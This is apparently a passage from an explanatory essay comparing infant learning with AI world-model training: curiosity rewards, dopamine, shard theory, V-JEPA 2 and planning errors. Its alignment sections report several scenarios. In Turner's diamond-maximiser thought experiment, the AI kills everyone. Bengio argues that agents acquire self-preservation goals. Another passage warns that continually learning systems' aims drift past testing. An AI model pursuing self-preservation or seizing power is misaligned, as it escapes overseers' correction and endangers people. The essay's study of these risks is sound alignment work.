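Engineers have tried the opposite approach and rewarded learners for being wrong. In the early 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an agent whose intrinsic reward was its own prediction error. In the notation of Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, it is

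reward = ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖

where s is the present situation, a is the action, s′ is what actually comes next, and θ(s, a) is what the learner's world model predicted. The agent goes where its model is worst, and the model learns from what the agent finds there. A dark room earns nothing.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this kind of reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents never received the game score during training, but one version still scored higher than a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns, which are harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks. It also avoids losing, because losing brings back the original wall, which it can predict very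 well.

The agents needed no external reward to play, but the games' design helped them. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next, so curious players usually score points too. This failed in a few games, where curious agents could do worse than random ones. Like game designers, parents who hand a baby one toy after another make her curiosity look more effective than it might be if she were alone.

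An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching something random. If its maze contains a television showing random static, no model can predict the static, so the error never falls and the agent can keep collecting reward by watching it. This weakens the claim that a learner can get good data by seeking its own errors. Random events do little harm to a learner that doesn't choose its data, because the corrections they cause largely cancel out.

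One way to keep unpredictable noise from distracting a curious agent is to ignore whatever the agent cannot affect. Some agents predict only the features of the picture that help them work out which action they have just taken, and television static is not one of these. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this method failed when Burda's team gave the agent a remote control. The agent could then affect the static, so the static counted as relevant even though it was still unpredictable.

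Schmidhuber proposed a different remedy, rewarding learning progress instead of error. In its simplest form, this is how much the error falls after one learning step:

reward = e(before the step) − e(after the step)

where e is the prediction error. Bhaskara and Wang point out that a single event gives a poor estimate of how predictable a situation is. A small example shows how this can go wrong. A rattle always makes the same sound, with value 1, while static is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learner starts by predicting 0 for the rattle and 0.5 for the static. After each event, it moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards what it heard. Its error on that event therefore always falls by a tenth, even for static. The progress reward for the static stays at 0.05 for ever, while the reward for the rattle falls as the learner gets used to it.

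| | Reward for error | Reward for progress on the last event | Reward for error above the noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rattle, first shake | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rattle, eighth shake | 0.48 | 0.048 | 0.48 |
| Static | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

By the eighth shake, either of the first two rewards is higher for the static than for the rattle. If the learner took smaller steps over time, its progress reward for static would shrink too, but a learner that has to keep adapting can't reduce its steps to zero.

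Bhaskara and Wang's own reward subtracts the noise floor, the error that would remain even after unlimited training, from the prediction error. A second network estimates this floor for each situation. They argue that the estimate is easier to learn than the world model, because the network has to learn only how hard a situation is to predict, not what will happen in it. In a simple grid world with both predictable and random places, agents using this reward learned better world models, and learned them faster, than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, used a different measure of progress for an agent that looked around a simulated three-dimensional room. The agent looked towards complicated but learnable behaviour, and its world model became more accurate than those of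 agents with other kinds of curiosity.

A third approach rewards changes in the learner's beliefs about the hidden state, which is close to the information gain that Poli's group measured in infants. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) cites work by Tinker, Doya and Tani in which agents of this kind coped better with noise than agents rewarded for prediction error. But *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls exploration in the presence of such distractions an open problem.

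The successful agents in these experiments got no external reward, so in one sense they support the premise. But researchers had to define curiosity for them, and a poor definition left the agent watching the television. If babies have a reward for learning progress, evolution probably supplied it, along with a liking for faces, warmth and food. A baby who likes looking at faces will get far more data about them than a learner driven only by progress.

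### Dopamine and errors about neutral events

In the brain, learning from reward and learning by prediction may share some machinery. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when an animal gets more reward than it expected, and less when an expected reward doesn't come. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in 1997 that this firing matches an error signal from reinforcement learning:

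δ = r + γ · V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward received, V is the reward the animal expects from a situation onwards, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The signal δ is a single number that contains no information about how things look, sound or taste. If a rat expects chocolate milk and gets vanilla milk that it likes just as much, δ is zero even though the rat predicted the wrong taste.

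In 2017 Geoffrey Schoenbaum's group reported that when rats had learned to expect one flavour of milk and got another they liked equally, their dopamine neurons fired more. A possible explanation is that the rats found the surprise itself exciting, in which case the neurons would still be signalling reward, but of the intrinsic kind.

Another experiment from the same group, led by Melissa Sharpe, is harder to explain this way. Rats learned that a neutral cue, A, came before another neutral cue, X. Then A appeared together with a new cue, C, and X followed as usual. Since the rats already expected X after A, they had no prediction error to learn from, and rats normally learn little about C this way. But when the researchers used light to activate the dopamine neurons just as X began, the rats learned that C led to X. After X was later paired with food, they looked for food when C appeared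 alone. Suppressing the neurons in the gap between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning the link between them. The dopamine signal therefore seems able to drive learning about which event follows which, even when neither event has any value.

Matthew Gardner, Schoenbaum and Samuel Gershman proposed in 2018 that dopamine signals errors about many features of the world, including reward. On this view, the same signal could help fill in a table like M, in which each place has its own prediction error. It is unclear how far this applies to the visual cortex, which receives fewer connections from midbrain dopamine neurons than areas further forward do.

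These findings do not show that a baby needs reward to learn what follows what, since Sharpe's cues had no value when the rats learned the link. They do make "without reward" a less certain description of some experiments, because an animal that gets no food or water may still release dopamine when something new happens. The 2026 reanalysis of the mouse recordings likewise does not claim that mice without water learned without any reinforcement. Zhong and colleagues recorded cortical neurons and did not measure dopamine, so the new corridors could have produced a signal that helped the unrewarded mice learn.

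## What follows for AI systems that learn world models

A baby's knowledge and desires could come from different signals, even if dopamine helps animals learn which neutral event follows which. If she builds most of her world model by prediction, she can know a great deal about a thing before she wants it, and a few rewards may then be enough to make her want it. AI developers could copy this by training a network to predict and giving it goals separately, perhaps much later.

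### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example of learning to want something is a baby with a juice pouch. Her brain has a simple hardwired circuit that produces a reward when she tastes sugar. One day she happens to grab a pouch in front of her and drink, and the reward strengthens whatever computations were active just before. After a few such drinks, she tends to grab any pouch she sees in front of her.

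By then, she has learned by prediction that things continue to exist when she can't see them. When a pouch is behind her, some circuit in her brain represents that the juice is there. If she happens to turn round, she sees the pouch, grabs it and drinks, and the reward strengthens the link between that representation and turning round. Once she can predict the results of her own movements, she can also compare several movements in her head and choose one that brings the juice within reach.

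The sugar circuit could not have taught her all this by itself. It responds to a taste, and her genes can't connect it to the concept of juice being behind her, because they don't determine which cells will represent that concept. If she had not already learned the concept by prediction, she would have had to learn it from rewards too, and each drink gives her only a single number as a reward.

Pope and Turner call the result a shard, an influence on her decisions that becomes active in certain situations. In CHAI's adult example, a friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke.

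They conclude that the baby comes to care mainly about juice, not the reward signal. The reward changed her brain, but she plans using concepts of pouches and where they are. *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview of the research programme, illustrates this with heroin. Most people avoid it, even though they know it would strongly activate their reward circuits, because they foresee that they would then neglect other things they care about. This is weak evidence, since someone who wanted only reward might also avoid heroin to escape the misery of addiction.

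*Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) compared shard theory with psychology and neuroscience. The theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to particular cues, but it leaves out top-down influences. For example, someone who hears that a favourite food contains poison may stop wanting it without having had a bad experience eating it.

### Prediction first and reward second

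Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, turned the juice story into a plan for training an AI to make lots of diamonds. Turner wanted to know whether developers could give an AI any chosen aim at all, and used diamonds because they are easier to define than what people value. In Turner's scenario, the AI eventually kills everyone so that it can make diamonds safely, but the training still counts as a success because the AI has the aim its developers chose.

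The training has four parts:

1. A large network learns to predict text, pictures and other data that contain more about diamonds than usual, so that it forms a concept of a diamond.
2. The network learns to control a robot by imitating people in simulations, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. The network gets a reward for approaching a diamond and a penalty for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object.
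4. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond to winning simulated chess games and then solving real mazes, and each ends with a reward near a diamond. The network continues to learn by prediction throughout.

The plan depends on the network learning a world model before the rewards begin. Because it already represents diamonds by then, a small change to its weights is enough to produce the rule "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it". That rule also separates the rewarded objects from the penalised ones. The network doesn't yet know that anyone is training it, so it can't choose to behave well to protect some other aim. Nobody has to define how pure a diamond must be, just as nobody has to define juice for the baby.

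Turner invented the details and did not expect the AI to care only about diamonds. It would probably also come to want power, human approval and, to some extent, reward. Turner leaves open whether the concept of a diamond would form, whether the rewards would attach to it, and whether the aim would survive a change in how the AI understands itself. If the AI thinks it is a robot and then learns that it runs on many computers in a server farm, it is unclear what "being near a diamond" would mean to it.

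Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that this training would not produce a capable AI (*Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*, 2022). He argued that if every task is about reaching diamonds, the robot learns to walk to diamonds but not to think. If the tasks require thinking, their rewards also strengthen many other goals. Soares also expected any diamond-like aim to split into aims about glittering things, stones cut in certain shapes, or being near a diamond.

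Turner answered that such aims could develop alongside the intended one instead of replacing it. Turner agreed that getting the diamond aim to form properly was difficult and a main way the plan could fail, but thought relatively simple measures would plausibly solve this. Critics also worried that if trainers sometimes rewarded the wrong object, the AI would learn to aim for whatever the trainers reward. Turner thinks a few mistakes would do little harm, because each would only slightly strengthen some unrelated habit.

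Much of this disagreement is about where ability comes from. If prediction supplies nearly all of it, developers need only a few rewards, which can all concern the chosen aim. If ability also needs many rewards, those rewards will shape aims too. Developers have since begun rewarding language models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, in order to make them more capable, which is closer to the situation Soares described.

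The plan also needs the network's concepts to match the trainers' concepts, which prediction doesn't guarantee. Othello-GPT represented discs as "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white. The transformers that predicted planets' positions from many past positions represented the shapes of the orbits better than the force acting on the planets. Trainers can attach a reward only to a concept that the network has or can build from its existing concepts with a little training.

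A comment under Turner's essay raised a further doubt about whether what the network learns early would shape what it learns later, as the plan requires. In a very large network, each update changes each weight only a little, so this effect could be weak. Training might then strengthen every computation that leads to a diamond instead of mostly the earliest one. But larger networks usually learn from more data, which could restore the effect.

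### Supplying the aim from outside

Another way to separate knowledge from aims is to leave lasting aims out of the network and give it a goal only when someone uses it. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) did this with a robot in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained V-JEPA 2's encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of anyone's commands. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. This predictor learned to predict the encoder's description of the next frame from the frames so far, the position of the arm and the next action.

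To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the outcome they want. The system looks for

actions = those that make ‖predicted description − description of the goal picture‖ smallest

The system can then make a move, look at the result and plan again, a method engineers call model predictive control. In two laboratories, robot arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, although the system had been trained without data from those robots or rewards for any task.

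In this design, the system's aim is the goal picture, which it can pursue only as far as the encoder's description captures it. For example, a robot can't put a cup the right way up if its encoder doesn't distinguish upright from upside down. The encoder learned what to describe from prediction alone. The survey *World Models* (2026) says that such systems learn which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, but the loss measures only whether something is predictable, and relevance depends on what somebody wants.

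Freezing the encoder probably helped. Zhang and colleagues' encoders came to represent mostly the room on the same collection of robot videos, and a frozen encoder can't change in that way during the second stage.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want to build a predictor that has no goals. Bengio thinks that agents tend to acquire the goal of preserving themselves, which could bring powerful ones into conflict with people. The proposed system, called Scientist AI, has a world model that produces causal theories and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. People could use it as a guardrail, for example by having it estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

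### Joining observation and action

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) keep separate signals for knowledge and aims but want them to work together at all times. They point out that engineers train language models in a long phase of prediction followed by a disconnected phase of reward, and that a system mostly stops learning once people start to use it.

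Their design has three parts:

- System A learns from observation, mainly by prediction.
- System B learns from action, by trying to reach goals.
- System M decides when to observe, act, plan or replay memories, and sends the data where they are needed.

System A can give System B a compact description of the world, a model to plan with and an intrinsic reward such as prediction error. These make up for System B's main weakness, the huge number of attempts that trial and error takes. System B can give System A better data, because observation alone doesn't determine what a learner should look at next and makes it hard to distinguish causes from coincidences. For example, a toddler can watch another child use a toy, try the same thing, fail, and go back to watching.

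System M receives only summaries, such as how large the prediction errors are, how uncertain the system is and how much energy the body has left. Dupoux and colleagues propose that its rules should not change during the system's life. Engineers would find good rules by simulating many lives and keeping the settings that work, as evolution did. Each life provides only one data point, so the search might take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of moments of learning.

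This design would make a system's aims harder to check. People can test a system before release once its training is finished, but if it keeps learning, its aims can change after the tests. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing System M and keeping the ability to restrict it. They also warn that intrinsic rewards can stop serving their intended purpose, as happens in animals with addiction. An AI driven by curiosity could develop similar problems.

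### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach many kinds of goals must have a world model, however it was trained. Here a world model means the ability to predict the results of actions, which requires more than forecasting. The theorem weakens the case for training in two stages, because an agent that became this capable through reward alone would also have a world model.

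The agent acts in a world with a limited number of states and fixed rules. It can see the world's whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as a repair in which each action has to work before the next. In the proof, a person learns what the agent knows by giving it choices. Suppose that pushing a cup tips it over with a probability of 0.3. The person could ask the agent to push the cup ten times and make it tip over either at most k times or more than k times, whichever the agent chooses. Its first move shows which it chose. A good agent chooses "more than k" when k is 2 and "at most k" when k is 3. This switch shows that the probability is about 0.3, without anyone having to look inside the agent.

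For any action and result, the error of this estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of the result, n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best one, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. An agent that succeeds only 10 per cent as often, but at goals of 1,001 steps, must also be within 0.07. Long goals therefore require accurate knowledge even from an agent that usually fails.

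For a rare outcome, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P is 0.01, an agent that handles 101 steps at the 90 per cent level may have an error of up to 0.015, so it could be a very good agent and still treat the event as impossible. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also notes that a world model for such agents doesn't have to capture everything.

This does not apply to agents that only care about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is more likely to work, but it makes the same choice whether the two actions' chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.6 and 0.5. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can infer useful bounds on these probabilities from the agent's choices.

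*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't see everything, like a baby whose ball is behind the sofa. Neither proof depends on how the agent learned. An agent that learned only from reward can therefore have a world model, and finding a world model in an agent doesn't show that it learned by prediction.

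The theorem doesn't show how easily an agent can learn its world model. According to *Shard Theory*, reward is too sparse to train a randomly connected network to be very capable in a complicated environment, so the network also needs some kind of prediction. The theorem also doesn't show that the model is a separate part of the network. The model could be spread over the same weights as the agent's aims, and then developers couldn't easily remove the aims and keep the model.

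### Aims inside a predictor

Knowledge and aims can also mix in a network that has never received a reward, because predicting people well requires a model of what they want. For example, a language model can better predict how a letter to a landlord continues if it infers whether the writer wants a repair or wants to move out. Ehrlich and colleagues' transformers likewise represented the beliefs of each of the two artificial agents whose behaviour they predicted.

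This alone doesn't make those aims the predictor's own. On AXRP, Pope said that minimising predictive loss is not a goal of the language model GPT-4, insofar as it has any goals. But Pope argued that people's values affect which plans they think of. Someone who is asked how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. If a network learns to produce the plans that people produce, it probably picks up some of this preference.

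An AI that picked up its aims by imitating people would have a head start on sensible ones, but Bengio and colleagues warn that it may also inherit people's flaws and amplify them. Their proposal therefore includes measures to prevent unintended agency. People could also add agency on purpose. V-JEPA 2, for example, became able to act on a goal once its developers added a predictor of what each action leads to, a picture of the goal, and a search for actions that would reach it. The safety of a predictor without goals therefore depends on the person who supplies one.

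Later training with rewards can also change what a network has learned. In the two-weight chain, an error changes the weight into the detector as well as the weight out of it, so an error in reward can change detectors that the network learned through prediction. If every juice pouch that leads to a reward is red, the rewards could make the pouch detector respond more to redness, and the baby would get worse at recognising pouches of other colours. Reward also seemed to change how the mouse cortex represented the two corridors.

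Turner's plan would continue prediction training while the network receives rewards, which should correct some of this damage. As the network learns more about the world, its concepts might change into ones that people don't have, but Turner expects it to keep using its original concept of a diamond because doing so earns rewards. Nobody has tested whether this works in a network that is learning a great deal at the same time.

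### Low prediction error and bad plans

A learner that keeps its knowledge separate from its aims needs a world model that is useful for aims it doesn't have yet. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prediction error, the obvious measure of a world model's quality, can be a poor guide to it.

A planner compares actions, so it needs to know how their results differ. Suppose a robot can push a block left, to position −1, or right, to position +1, and the goal is at +10:

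| | Left push | Right push | Average squared error | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happens | −1 | +1 | | Right |
| Model 1 predicts | 2 | 4 | 9 | Right |
| Model 2 predicts | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.25 | Left |

Model 1 has four times the error of Model 2 but chooses the correct push, because its predictions for both pushes are off by the same amount in the same direction. Model 2 predicts the average outcome correctly but reverses the difference between the pushes, so it chooses the wrong one. Model 1's shared error can still cause a wrong choice if the goal is elsewhere. With the goal at +1, it would still choose the left push, because it predicts 2 for the left push and 4 for the right, and 2 is closer to 1.

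Min and colleagues split the error of actual world models in the same way, into the error in the average outcome across candidate actions and the error in how each outcome differs from that average. They used four kinds of model on four simulated tasks: pushing a block, moving between two rooms, positioning a jointed arm and moving a cube. For each task, they restored 256 starting situations exactly and compared 300 candidate action sequences from each.

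The error in the average was larger than the error in the differences in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The researchers then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting only the differences left more total error than correcting only the average, but led to better rankings of the actions and better choices. In the others, at least one of the comparisons was too uncertain to show this. Tests with a fifth model favoured correcting the average on two tasks, so neither part is always the more important one to correct.

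They also looked for the stage at which planning goes wrong. For the fifth model, LeWorldModel, they ranked actions by how close the outcomes were to the goal in the model's descriptions, and compared this with the true physical ranking. On the jointed arm, the correlation was 0.46 with predicted outcomes and 0.98 with encodings of the real outcomes, so the encoder captured enough information and the predictions lost it. On the block, using the real outcomes raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.63. On the cube, it was near zero either way, so distances between the model's descriptions barely reflected how close the cube was to its goal, and a better predictor wouldn't help.

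The loss itself can encourage the problem. Let c measure how well the direction of the predicted differences agrees with the true direction, where 1 is perfect, and let g be their size compared with the true size. The error in the differences is

(1 − c²) + (g − c)²

If c is 0.4 and the predicted differences are the right size (g = 1), the error is 1.2. Shrinking them to 0.4 of their true size lowers the error to 0.84, although their direction is no better. Like the grey guess about the leaf, the smaller prediction avoids being very wrong. When Min and colleagues trained the block model further with squared error, the size of its predicted differences 20 steps ahead fell from 0.71 to 0.25 of the true size.

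Changing the objective has not yet solved this. In 72 training runs with six objectives, some measures of the differences improved, but the planner did not clearly succeed more often than it did after ordinary further training. On the jointed arm, one objective reduced the error in the differences by 8 per cent, while success fell by 2.3 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. In an extreme case, removing the penalty that prevents collapse reduced prediction error by a factor of about 10,000 but made planning worse on every task.

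All this took place in simulation, with actions that one model's planner proposed, and the corrections relied on true outcomes, which no real planner has. Still, the problem resembles one in The Flip Test, where video models also gave nearly the same prediction for situations with different outcomes.

### How far the comparison with infants goes

The studies of infants and of networks trained on children's recordings support the idea that a learner can acquire useful concepts before anyone rewards it for using them. They give much less support to a plan in which a network's training consists only of watching and then receiving a few rewards.

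V-JEPA 2 trained on a million hours of video, which would take a child more than 270 years to watch at ten waking hours a day. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old has been awake for about 1,100 hours, roughly one nine-hundredth of that million. The Zero-shot World Model learned about movement and depth from far less data than V-JEPA 2, so a million hours may not be necessary for that. But V-JEPA 2 learned by prediction from an enormous and varied collection of video that no baby has, so its success doesn't show that babies learn in the same way.

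Dupoux and colleagues also point out that no animal starts with a randomly connected brain, and that the body makes learning easier. A newborn sees only blurred shapes, and her muscles tend to move together, so she has fewer things to learn at once. Both limits loosen as she grows. The robot arm went through no such development, and its data came from people who already knew how to move it.

Infants and AI systems differ most in how much of their learning comes from action. V-JEPA 2 trained on about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of video. A baby acts during nearly all of her waking hours, if only by turning her eyes towards faces and voices, and some skills depend mainly on action. Children learn to walk by rolling, crawling and falling, without first copying how adults walk, and even infants with hearing loss start to babble. Min and colleagues' results suggest this might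 matter because video without a record of actions does little to teach a learner the differences between actions.

The timing also differs, because a baby receives rewards from birth onward, including while she is building her world model. Pope takes this as a reason to mix the two signals in machines, and on AXRP he pointed to an Anthropic experiment that used human preferences throughout a language model's prediction training instead of adding them at the end. The example of infants therefore supports using different signals for knowledge and aims, but not using them at different times.

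Dupoux and colleagues propose comparing people and machines by how much experience they need, such as the number of attempts to learn a new video game or the hours of speech to learn a language as well as a child does. Comparing networks the same way, when they differ only in how much of their data comes from their own actions, would show how much of a baby's advantage comes from acting.
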